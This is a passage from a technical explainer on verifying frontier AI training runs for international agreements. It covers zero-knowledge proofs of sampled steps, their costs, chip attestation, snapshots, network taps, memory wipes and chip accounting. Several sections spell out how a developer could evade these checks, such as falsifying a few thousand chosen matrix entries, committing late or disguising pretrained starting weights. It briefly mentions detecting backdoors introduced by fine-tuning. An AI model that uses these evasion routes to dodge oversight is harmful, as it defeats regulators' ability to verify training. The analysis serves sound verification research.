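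Other limits could rule out a reinforcement learning phase or cap the share of the data that a public classifier flags. To check the cap, the proof would run the classifier on a random sample of the committed dataset. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 documents would be enough to estimate the flagged share to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. A sample of this size could support a limit of, for example, 2 per cent, but not a claim that the dataset contains no forbidden documents.

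### How the program checks a number without rerunning the step

The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly while keeping some of its inputs secret. The developer's GPUs, not the program, carry out the training step. The developer gives the results to the program as "hints", which the program checks before accepting.

The matrix example from the previous section shows how the check works. The input has a row (3, 4), the weights have a column (5, 7), and the developer has committed to 43 as the corresponding entry in the product. If the verifier's seed selects that entry:

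1. The developer supplies the row, the column and the 43 as hints.
2. The program checks a Merkle path for each hint, so the developer cannot substitute more convenient numbers.
3. The program multiplies and adds in the order given in the specification: 3 × 5 = 15, then 15 + 4 × 7 = 43.
4. The result matches, so the entry passes. If the developer had committed to 44, it would fail.

The program also has to reproduce the GPU's rounding. The weights and inputs are in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, and the running totals are in 32 bits. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a string of digits called the mantissa, all of which a proof system can treat as whole numbers. For example, the GPU might multiply 3 by 5, which BF16 represents as 192/128 × 2^1 and 160/128 × 2^2. The proof checks the product of the mantissas, 192 × 160 = 30,720, and the sum of the exponents, 1 + 2 =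 3, which gives 30,720/16,384 × 2^3 = 15. Further equations check the rounding and the addition to the running total.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, which are the equations the proof system has to satisfy. An activation function such as ReLU takes about 15, using a lookup table that lists the output for every input. This is possible because BF16 has only 65,536 possible values.

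Freivalds' algorithm would be much faster than checking entries one by one, but it can reject correct floating-point results. Suppose a computer rounds to three significant digits and multiplies the row (1, 1) by a matrix B with rows (100, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). The first entry of the product is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the second is 0.4. To test this with the vector (1, 1), the verifier adds the two entries and gets 100.4, which rounds to 100. It then multiplies B by the vector, which gives (100, 0.8), and adds those numbers to get 100.8, which rounds to 101. Because the two results differ, the verifier rejects a correct product. Cryptographers are working on versions that tolerate small errors, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think such a version could reduce the computation needed for proofs by a factor of 10 to 100.

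Each type of chip also needs its own set of rounding rules. If the program's rules differed even slightly from the chip's, honest developers would fail the check.

### A specification that the verifier never sees

The specification lists the model's layers and their sizes, the optimizer, the number formats, the order of additions and the random seeds. The verifier sees only the specification's hash, though it can infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size. The program that reads the specification is public, but it works for any model, so it doesn't reveal the training procedure. This is an advantage over most proofs of training, in which the public verification algorithm encodes the procedure, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* explains.

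However, a verifier who never sees the procedure learns only that the developer followed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, describes how a developer could exploit such freedom by submitting "training" code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data. The proposed specification format makes that harder because it allows only a fixed list of standard operations, such as matrix products, activations and known optimizers. The verifier would have to ask for a separate proof to learn anything more specific about the procedure.

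### How many entries to check

The program checks 4,605 random entries from each large matrix product. As with replayed segments, the chance of catching a false result is 1 − (1 − f)^k, where f is the share of wrong entries and k is the number of entries checked. The table applies this formula to a product with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 34 million entries.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Number of wrong entries | Chance that 4,605 checks find one |
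|---|---|---|
| 1% | 340,000 | All but about 1 in 10^20 |
| 0.1% | 34,000 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 3,400 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 340 | 4.5% |

The failure probability of 10^-20 therefore applies only to a developer who falsifies at least 1 per cent of a matrix. A developer who changes 3,400 carefully chosen entries will probably escape detection. The verifier would have to check about 460,000 entries per product to catch that change with the same near-certainty, and the proof would take roughly 100 times as long.

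The check on attention is weaker. GPUs compute attention without writing the intermediate scores to main memory, so the developer cannot commit to them. The program has to recompute each sampled output from scratch, using every earlier token in the text. To save work, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sample only 500 outputs. If 1 per cent of all attention outputs are wrong, a sample of that size misses all the wrong ones about once in 150 times.

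### What a proof costs

Most of the cost comes from long sums. In the 405-billion-weight model, an entry in the largest matrix products is a sum of up to 53,248 terms. Each product in the forward pass also needs two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the input and one for the gradient of the weights. For one of the three large matrices in a layer's feed-forward block (the part that follows attention), the three sums have 16,384, 53,248 and 2,048 terms. Checking 4,605 entries of each takes

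90 × 4,605 × 71,680 ≈ 3×10^10 constraints

With the other matrices, attention and activations included, each layer has about 2.1×10^11 constraints, and all 126 layers have 2.6×10^13. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, so 1,024 GPUs can prove about 10^9 per second. Proving a full step then takes 26,000 seconds, or just over seven hours, and costs about $14,000.

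Sampling is essential even at this rate. Checking every entry of the forward product for one 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix would take 5×10^13 constraints, nearly twice the budget for the whole sampled step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an unsampled step would take 5.5×10^18 constraints. That looks too high, since adding up the matrix products at their own rate gives about 2×10^17, but even the lower figure would take 1,024 GPUs about seven years.

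They suggest mixing a few full-step proofs with many smaller ones, over a run of 100,000 steps.

| What the proof covers | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row, forward or backward | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
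| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total cost is $326,000, or about 0.33 per cent of the training budget. Recursion would combine the proofs into a single proof of about 200 kilobytes, which the verifier could check in milliseconds on a laptop.

The estimated cost of proving a full step is probably much too low, because it assumes 2,048 tokens per step and a frontier batch has millions. Most of the sampled sums stay the same length as the batch grows, but each weight-gradient sum has a term for every token, so a batch of 4 million tokens gives it 4 million terms instead of 2,048. If the program checked these sums in full, a step would need about 57 times as many constraints, and its proof would take 17 days on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $800,000. A developer could commit to partial sums and let the verifier sample those as well, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have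 not worked out what that would cost or how it would affect security.

### What the audit would catch

The security analysis adds up the probabilities of each way a developer could cheat undetected. The developer could break a commitment, learn the seed early or forge a proof, but good cryptography makes these extremely unlikely. The main risk is that the sample misses every false step. If 1 per cent of steps are false and the verifier requests proofs of 1,000 steps, the chance of this is 0.99^1,000, or about 4 in 100,000.

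But the $326,000 plan includes only ten full-step proofs, which would miss all the false steps about 90 per cent of the time. The smaller proofs help a lot if a false step is wrong throughout, because any of them could then expose it, but much less if the developer falsifies only one operation. A step has about 2,600 large matrix products. If 1 per cent of steps each contained one badly falsified product, the whole plan would have about a 17 per cent chance of finding any of them.

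Fully proving 1,000 steps would cost about $14 million at the small-batch price. This would add 14 per cent to the training budget, more than the entire estimated slowdown of training. Even then, a developer who falsified only one step in 100,000 would have a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applies to replay, and call their protocol "detection-grade".

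The timing of the commitments also leaves a gap. To save work during training, the developer does not hash the intermediate results inside the feed-forward blocks. It recreates them and commits to them only when the verifier challenges the step. In the security analysis, a single seed determines every entry to be checked, and the developer already knows that seed when it makes this late commitment. It could put correct values in the checked entries and choose the others to produce a false result. The verifier could prevent this by drawing new random entries after the late commitment, but the published analysis doesn't include that extra round.

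Storage is also a problem, because the verifier reveals the seed only at the end of training. By then, the developer has deleted the weights for most of the sampled steps, since it keeps only the most recent 100 steps, which take 81 terabytes. Keeping the weights for all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes, and the optimizer's state would take far more. The developer could recreate old steps by exact replay from checkpoints. Alternatively, the verifier could use a separate seed for each block of steps and have the proofs finished before the developer deletes the data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline this version but have not proved a security bound for it. In every version, the verifier rejects the run if the developer cannot produce the data for a sampled step, because otherwise a cheating developer could claim to have lost the incriminating data.

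### Enforcing a compute limit

A verifier who only wants to enforce a compute limit needs far fewer proofs. A developer hiding compute has to change something large, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe how to detect four such changes:

- If the layers are wider than declared, the committed weights have the wrong shape and a Merkle path fails.
- If the model has more layers than declared, the gradient at the last declared layer does not match the specification.
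- If the developer uses more data than declared, some inputs are not in the committed dataset.
- If the developer runs more steps than declared, the network monitor counts too many.

For extra data, suppose the developer uses α times as much as it declared. A random input then belongs to the declared data with probability 1/α, so Q checks find an undeclared input with probability

1 − α^−Q

Two checks are enough for a 99 per cent chance of catching a run that used ten times the declared data. The same chance takes seven checks if the run used twice the declared data, and 49 if it used 10 per cent more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that enforcing a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000 in total.

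The list omits a fifth method, starting from a model that is already trained. The developer commits to its starting weights, but the basic design does not prove that those weights were random. A developer could do most of its training elsewhere and declare the result as its starting point, and the genesis proof would still pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a possible proof of where the starting weights came from but leave it to future work. Without such a proof, the compute limit covers only the training that the developer did after committing. Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights from a hash of the dataset, which could close this gap if the proof program also checked the derivation.

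### Which figures come from measurements

Determinism and hashing account for almost all of the estimated 2 to 10 per cent slowdown in training. Only the determinism figure comes from timing real training, on a model about one-sixtieth the size of the 405-billion-weight target.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from determinism | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
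| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for software that nobody has written yet |
| Cost of storing 100 steps of weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Constraints per multiplication and addition | 90 | Estimate, with a likely range of 50 to 150 |
| Constraints proved per GPU per second | 1 million | Assumption based on an existing virtual machine |
| Time to prove a full step | 7 hours | Calculated from the estimates above |
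| Size of the final proof | 200 kilobytes | Estimate |

Less optimised hashing software would slow training by 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, which could push the total slowdown slightly above 10 per cent. That total also excludes tensor parallelism, for which no fast deterministic method exists yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that the assumed proving speed may be too optimistic for floating-point work. If proving were ten times slower, a full-step proof would take three days and cost $140,000, but training would not slow any further.

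### Comparison with the 500,000-fold estimate

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues credit Baker and colleagues with the earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They describe the overhead of their own method as roughly five orders of magnitude lower and conclude that proofs at frontier scale are feasible.

The 500,000-fold overhead compares proving a computation with doing it, while the 2 to 10 per cent comes mainly from slowing down training so that the developer can prove parts of it later. The proposed plan leaves 99.99 per cent of the steps without a full proof. Fully proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, even at the optimistic price for small batches, and each proof would still cover only a sample of entries.

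A closer comparison is the ratio of proving time to running time for a single step. At the speed assumed earlier for the Llama run, one H100 could run the 2,048-token step in about 12 seconds. The proof takes about 7,400 GPU-hours, or roughly two million times as long. Larger batches lower the ratio, to about 60,000 at 4 million tokens if the program checks the weight gradients in full. By this measure, the new design is between several times worse and several times better than the old estimate. Almost all of the saving comes from leaving most of the run unproved.

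That may be a good trade-off for a government enforcing a compute threshold, which does not need a proof of every multiplication and could learn a lot from a few dozen well-chosen checks. But the earlier estimate still indicates roughly what it would take to prove a whole run with current methods.

### The backward pass

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the backward pass, where backpropagation calculates the gradients, the greatest risk to their plan. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, not even for a model with only a million weights.

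Sun and colleagues have already proved backpropagation for a network with 10 million weights, and the IACR lists another system with "fully provable back-propagation". Both use fixed-point numbers. The obstacle is proving the same calculation with a GPU's rounding, so that every gradient matches the developer's record to the last bit.

In principle, the backward pass needs little that is new. Its matrix products use the same multiplications and additions as the forward pass, and tables can supply the slopes of the activation functions. The optimizer also needs square roots and divisions, at about 200 constraints each. But nobody has run these parts together, and the proposal's worked example gives the proof program's instructions for only part of a forward pass. The backward pass also has the design's most awkward calculations, including the long sums over a batch and the attention gradients,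 whose order of addition normally varies from run to run.

The proposed test is to prove a full forward and backward pass for a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with at least a million weights, and to match the GPU's gradients exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they will have to redesign the protocol if this is impossible. A success would show that the method works but would provide little evidence of how much computation it would need for a model 400,000 times larger.

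The commitments could be useful even without the proofs. A verifier could replay the sampled steps in a sealed facility of the kind that *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favours, and compare the results with the published Merkle roots. Replaying the 2,048-token step would take seconds of GPU time instead of the thousands of hours needed to prove it, so the verifier could check far more of the run. However, the developer would have to let its weights and data into the facility.

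## Hardware evidence and the problem of undeclared training

Replaying or proving a sample of steps shows that those steps are correct, but not that any chip carried out the other steps or that the developer trained nothing else. In the one-weight model, anyone can work out the step from 2 to 2.18 by hand, and the hash of the result would be the same as if a GPU had computed it. The hash would also be the same if the developer had trained a second model alongside the first.

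Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that when a scheme relies only on commitments, the developer produces all the evidence, so it could publish mutually consistent commitments for computations that never took place. Shavit likewise accepts that publishing hashed transcripts of its large runs would not prove that a company had trained no other models. To close either gap, the verifier needs evidence from the hardware.

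### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

Shavit's framework starts with the chips and is used to check what each one has been doing, whereas most proofs of training trace the origin of a given model.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also hashes the copy and keeps the hash where the owner cannot change it.
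2. For each of these snapshots, the owner gives the verifier a hashed transcript of the training run that produced it.
3. On a cluster that both sides trust, they check by partial replay that the transcript leads to the snapshot, and that the run followed the rules.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of the owner's chips. They check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
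5. Governments maintain a directory of who owns each chip, so that the inspectors know what to sample from.

A large model is spread over many chips, so one snapshot contains only a slice of the weights. Shavit argues that a slice is enough to identify the run, because a different training history is very unlikely to produce the same millions of numbers. However, a slice doesn't show how large the run was, so the owner also has to keep transcripts of its small runs.

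The number of inspections depends on how likely a random chip is to hold evidence. For a run that lasts as long as the interval between inspections, this probability is

q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT))

where H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number a chip can perform per day, T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips the developer owns, and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The first factor is the share of the chips that the run needs. The second is the chance that a chip has taken at least one snapshot. After n inspections, the chance of finding evidence is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, as with replayed segments.

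Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and the verifier is looking for a month-long run of 10^25 operations. At full rated speed, the run needs about 3,900 of the chips, or 3.9 per cent. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the chips in the run will have taken one within the month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.7 per cent chance of holding evidence of the run, and inspecting 62 chips a month gives a 90 per cent chance of finding some.

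A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the owner could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, though the verifier can compensate by looking for runs that reach half the limit.

Larger runs are easier to find. A month-long run of Grok 4's estimated size would need about 193,000 H100s. Even if these were scattered among ten million H100s worldwide, 125 inspections a month would be enough to find the run. Shavit also considers a run of 10^25 operations in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding it would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each handled 1,000 chips a year. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

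The directory of owners looks feasible because few factories make advanced chips. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could produce chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller. An international body could count the chips as they leave the factory and record each change of owner.

Many older chips are missing from any such directory and lack the necessary security features. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and nobody can reliably distinguish that work from training. Shavit would exempt some chips until someone can. The guarantee would then cover only chips the owner lets the verifier monitor, which falls well short of showing that no other training took place.

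### From a device key to a signed measurement

The snapshots are useful only if the verifier knows that the chip was running the right firmware. Attestation can provide evidence of this. The details vary between products, but it generally works as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The chip signs messages with the secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. Verda, a cloud company, describes Nvidia GPUs as having a unique identity of this kind.
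2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware. It combines the hashes into a single value, called a measurement.
3. The verifier sends a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurement, which prevents the owner from reusing an old statement.
4. The verifier checks the signature and certificate, then compares the measurement with the value for the approved software.

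The toy hash from the first section shows how a measurement works. Suppose the firmware has a hash of 47, the program that loads the operating system has a hash of 49, and the operating system has a hash of 27. Starting from 0, the machine multiplies its running value by 3, adds 5 times the next hash and takes the remainder after division by 97. The running value becomes 41, then 77, then 75. If someone had modified the loading program so that its hash was 50, the final value would have been 90 instead of 75.

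AI servers need more than one of these statements. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests a system in which an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU each produce their own. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the attestation succeeds. This process is part of confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts data and isolates programs so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter them.

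The measurement identifies the software that started, but doesn't show what the software then did. For evidence about training, the program has to hash the data and weights and include the hashes in a signed statement, and someone has to examine the program to confirm that it does this correctly.

The verifier must trust the companies that designed and made the chips, trust them to keep their signing keys safe, and trust that nobody has broken into the chip. Confidential computing is mainly meant to protect a customer from a cloud operator. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia's security model assumes an attacker may control the operating system and read the connections between chips, but that everything inside the processor and GPU packages is safe. That is a stronger assumption when the party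 that might cheat owns the chips and can keep them for years. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections, and wants inspectors to look for the damage this usually causes.

States may not trust the manufacturers either. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a few companies own the designs, so an international agreement would depend on firms in particular countries. *Verification for International AI Governance* reports that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Open designs would help, and Shavit reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use one called Caliptra for the part of the chip that anchors its security. But states would still need to confirm that the factory had followed the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

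### A demonstration on a fine-tuning run

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, a working example of attested training. AICert is a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, and Mithril Security, a start-up. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component available in most servers.

The TPM records measurements of the firmware and other software as the machine starts. AICert then links the hashes of the training code and data to the hash of the finished weights in a signed certificate. Nobody has to repeat the training, so the method avoids errors from chips that round differently from one run to the next.

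The demonstration covered only fine-tuning, with public data, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It used virtual TPMs, so the verifier has to trust the cloud provider as well. Aguirre and Millet call the certificates "unforgeable", but they say that no third party has audited the system and that its robustness is untested. They suggest that a verifier could use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but the certificate can only show which data went in, and the system does not yet detect poisoned data. They report no figures for how much AICert slows training.

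### What confidential training costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured how much confidential computing slows a server with eight Nvidia B200s. They ran each job with the protection on and off, using the same disks and GPUs. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower with the protection on, while inference in a well-configured system was 1 to 3 per cent slower. For the training tests, they used two of the company's own models, with 41 billion and about 43 billion weights.

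Almost all of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between the GPUs. The calculations inside each GPU run at nearly full speed. Lee and colleagues explain why encrypting this traffic can slow training so much. When each GPU trains on different data, the GPUs have to add up their gradients at every step. They usually do this by passing pieces of the gradients around a ring, which takes four rounds for three GPUs and six for four. In every round, each GPU must encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives.

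In tests on four GPUs, confidential training took 8.68 times as long as ordinary training on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times. These results are not directly comparable with those from the B200 server, because the models and the division of work differed, but they show that the overhead depends heavily on how the GPUs communicate.

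Neither test is enough to estimate the overhead of a frontier run. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently, and they left out attestation time. On a $100 million run, an overhead of 10 to 13 per cent would be $10 million to $13 million. Confidential computing also disables a feature of Nvidia's switches that sends data to several GPUs at once. The deterministic method that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues used for sums within a server probably relies on that feature, so developers may struggle to combine exact replay with confidential computing at the speeds measured for each.

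### Network taps and attested network cards

A verifier can also watch the traffic between servers. If the developer ran the declared steps, the gradients from those steps must have crossed the network, so a record of the traffic should match the results of a replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose two ways to make that record.

| | Auditor-owned tap | Attested network card |
|---|---|---|
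| How it works | A separate device copies and hashes the traffic | The server's own network card hashes the traffic and signs the result |
| What the verifier must trust | Its own device and its physical installation | The card's manufacturer, firmware and secret key |
| Main advantage | Better protection against a powerful state or company | Works with existing clusters |
| Main difficulty | Needs an open design that can keep up with the network | Weaker if someone compromises the firmware or supply chain |

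They would start with network cards and move to taps once a standard design exists. With either device, someone still has to work out exactly how the numbers in a training step correspond to the data sent over the network, which they describe as the central unsolved engineering problem.

Neither device can record traffic between GPUs in the same server, which travels over separate links. If a developer splits its matrix multiplications among those GPUs, both devices will therefore miss much of the communication. Protected software on the GPUs could record this traffic, but the verifier would then have to trust the GPU manufacturer again. A tap also provides no information about chips on other networks.

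Taps have a political advantage over new security features in AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that taps do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could build them together or test each other's. Inspectors would still have to check that the data centre had no other network equipment. Baker and colleagues think that some taps could be added to existing chips, but that the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware around them. Researchers have not yet shown that a complete record of the traffic would rule out other work on the same cluster.

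### Wiping memory between jobs

A long undeclared training run must store its partly trained model, so it cannot pick up where it stopped if the developer has to wipe the whole cluster periodically. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey reports that the company Amodo Design tested a way to prove that a machine has been wiped. The machine fills its memory with data that the verifier can check, which leaves no room for anything else.

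The verifier sends a short seed, which the machine uses to calculate a value for every location in memory. Each value is a hash that depends on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows very little time for each answer.

The time limit matters because a machine that had kept other data in its memory would have to recalculate the missing values. Amodo's server processor could calculate 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 in the millisecond that Amodo assumed for a reply. Amodo designed the calculation so that rebuilding any tested value would take at least 65,536 hashes, too many to finish in time.

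Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200s. Scaling up those results gives an estimate of 43 minutes to wipe one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, excluding disks. Including 15 terabytes of disk storage, the wipe could take more than 24 hours, because the test disk wrote at only about 160 megabytes per second once its fast cache was full.

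If all the trays were wiped at once, a weekly stop of 43 minutes would take up 0.4 per cent of a cluster's time, while one of 24 hours would take up 14 per cent, so developers would have a strong reason to keep disks away from the machines that need wiping. The 43-minute estimate does not include the verifier's questions, and Amodo has not tested it on a GB200. Amodo also had to correct its original figures, which left out part of a security requirement.

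A small amount of memory has to hold the operating system and drivers during the wipe. Amodo aims to keep this below one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes). One gibibyte on each of 4,000 trays would total over 4 terabytes, about five times the size of Llama 3.1 405B's weights, so the allowance has to be small across the whole cluster as well as on each machine. A wipe also doesn't show what the chips did beforehand, so Amodo would combine it with network taps and replay.

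### Accounting for all the chips

As with training steps, a developer can show its declared chips much more easily than it can prove it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this an asymmetric burden of proof and suggests three ways to reduce it. States can declare their sites and activities, giving inspectors specific claims to check. Inspectors can search separately for anything missing from the declarations. Developers can also account for their chip-hours, and because the number of chips is limited, each hour accounted for leaves less computing capacity for undeclared training.

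Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s that each perform 4×10^14 useful operations a second, or about 40 per cent of their rated speed. In 90 days, they can perform about 3.1×10^26 operations. To rule out an undeclared run of 10^25 operations on those chips, the developer must account for about 97 per cent of that total. But if the chips could really have run at 42 per cent of their rated speed, they could have performed another 1.6×10^25 operations, which is enough for the undeclared run. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to better estimate how efficiently a cluster could have run.

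Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four questions:

- Did the declared training and other work happen as described?
- Do the declared models, data and code comply with the rules?
- Did the known clusters do any undeclared work?
- Are there large clusters that the verifier doesn't know about?

Replay and cryptographic proofs can show that declared training happened as described, but verifying that no other large training run took place also requires checking for undeclared work and hidden clusters. Even then, Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

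They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip did | Untrusted suppliers and older, insecure chips |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | New hardware and methods of analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work matches the measured activity | Margins of error, and the need for a trusted cluster |
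| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in people's accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Signs of hidden sites or activities | Hard for other countries to check |

The layers are useful together because a cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If a verifier had a 99 per cent chance of catching false training records but only a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, better training records would not help much. A second, independent way of finding hidden data centres, also with a 50 per cent chance of success, would raise the chance of finding one to 75 per cent.

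With fairly little preparation, states could start using the three layers that rely on people, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* likewise rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, though it predicts that five years of serious effort would change that.

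## From pre-training to the model that users are served

Even a complete proof of a dense pre-training run would describe a model that nobody outside the company uses. Before release, a developer usually trains the model further on selected examples, then with reinforcement learning, and then compresses the weights so that they run faster. Each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the developer can connect the proofs through commitments:

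C₀ → C₁ → C₂ → C₃ → reply

C₀ commits to the pre-trained weights, C₁ to the weights after fine-tuning on examples, C₂ to the weights after reinforcement learning, and C₃ to the compressed weights that the servers load. Each transition from one to the next needs its own proof. The transition from C₀ to C₁ is the easiest to prove, because its training steps have the same form as those in pre-training and are usually far fewer. The later transitions raise new problems, as does pre-training itself when the model isn't dense.

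### Mixture-of-experts models

Some layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has 400.7 billion weights but uses only 16.15 billion of them for any one token, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system that proves language-model inference on a single GPU.

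Suppose a router gives four experts scores of 2.1, 0.4, 2.0 and 1.3 and must pick the top two. The prover can supply a threshold of 2.0 and show that the two chosen experts score at least that much and the others score less. This is simpler than proving that it sorted the scores correctly, though ties need a fixed rule. Sable uses a threshold argument for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that picks 8 of 128 experts in each layer. In tests on a small model, the verifier rejected a proof in which one router weight had been changed by a single unit, and a proof in which a token went to an expert the router had not picked.

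In training, the developer also has to commit to the routing decisions at every step, because each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. In a batch of 4 million tokens, with 8 of 128 experts picked for each token, the average expert receives 250,000 tokens, and the gradient for each of its weights is a sum over those tokens. A verifier who samples one entry of that gradient has to know which tokens belong in the sum. If the developer could choose them after learning which entry the verifier had picked, it could add or drop tokens until the sum matched a false gradient.

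Routing also makes approximate replay less useful. If two experts score 2.0000 and 1.9999, a rounding difference in the last digit can send the token to a different expert, and the results differ by much more than a rounding error. Some training procedures limit how many tokens an expert can take, so a token's route can depend on the rest of the batch.

A verifier enforcing a compute limit has to count only the experts that each token used, because counting all the weights would overstate Maverick's training compute by a factor of about 25. Leaving weights unused reduces proving time less than it reduces training compute. Sable took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 121.8 seconds for the dense Qwen3-32B, which uses roughly ten times as many weights per token.

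### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to prove because the developer creates the training data during the run. In a common version, the model writes several answers to each question, a program or a second model scores them, and the optimizer makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A proof that covers only the update would not show that the model wrote the answers, so a developer could insert human-written text, give it a high score and train on it.

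The developer therefore has to prove that the model produced each answer. Models usually choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a random number of 0.72 selects the second, because it falls between 0.6 and 0.9. A developer who can choose the random numbers can choose the text, so the numbers have to come from a seed that the developer does not control. Sable's proofs cover random choices made from such a seed and the rule for ending a reply. The developer must also record which checkpoint produced each answer, because the copy that generates answers is often a few updates behind the latest weights.

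The scores need evidence too. If a program computes them, for example by running tests on code the model wrote, the developer can commit to the program and prove its output. If a reward model computes them, the developer has to commit to that model's weights and prove its inference, and the reward model's own training becomes part of the history. *VRMaaS* (2026) proposes offering verifiable reward models as a service. If people give the scores, signatures can show who gave each score but not whether it was sincere.

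Many procedures also penalise the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning. A simple version is

adjusted reward = reward − β × ln(p / p_ref)

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, p_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1, β = 0.1, p = 0.02 and p_ref = 0.01, the adjusted reward is 0.93. If the developer secretly used another reference model, which gave the answer a probability of 0.0001, the adjusted reward would fall to 0.47. The developer could steer training in this way without changing any question, answer or score. If the reference model is the one behind C₁, the chain already contains its commitment, and the proof only has to use it.

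A compute count has to include the answers that the developer throws away. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the model writes eight answers of equal length and the developer trains only on the best, generation takes 16 operations per weight for every 6 that training takes. A proof that covered only the updates would miss 73 per cent of the total.

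### Learning from other models

Developers also train on text generated by another model. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", often by matching the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. A process proof for the student can treat the teacher's output as ordinary data, but it will not show where that data came from.

The developer can extend the proof by committing to the teacher's weights and proving, for a random sample of the data, that the teacher produced it. The developer then also needs to prove how the teacher was trained, because a rule may count the teacher's compute as well as the student's.

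If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer cannot prove how that company trained the teacher. The developer could still prove which model wrote the text if the other company attached inference proofs to the teacher's replies. Otherwise, the developer can only name the teacher without proof.

### Training at several sites

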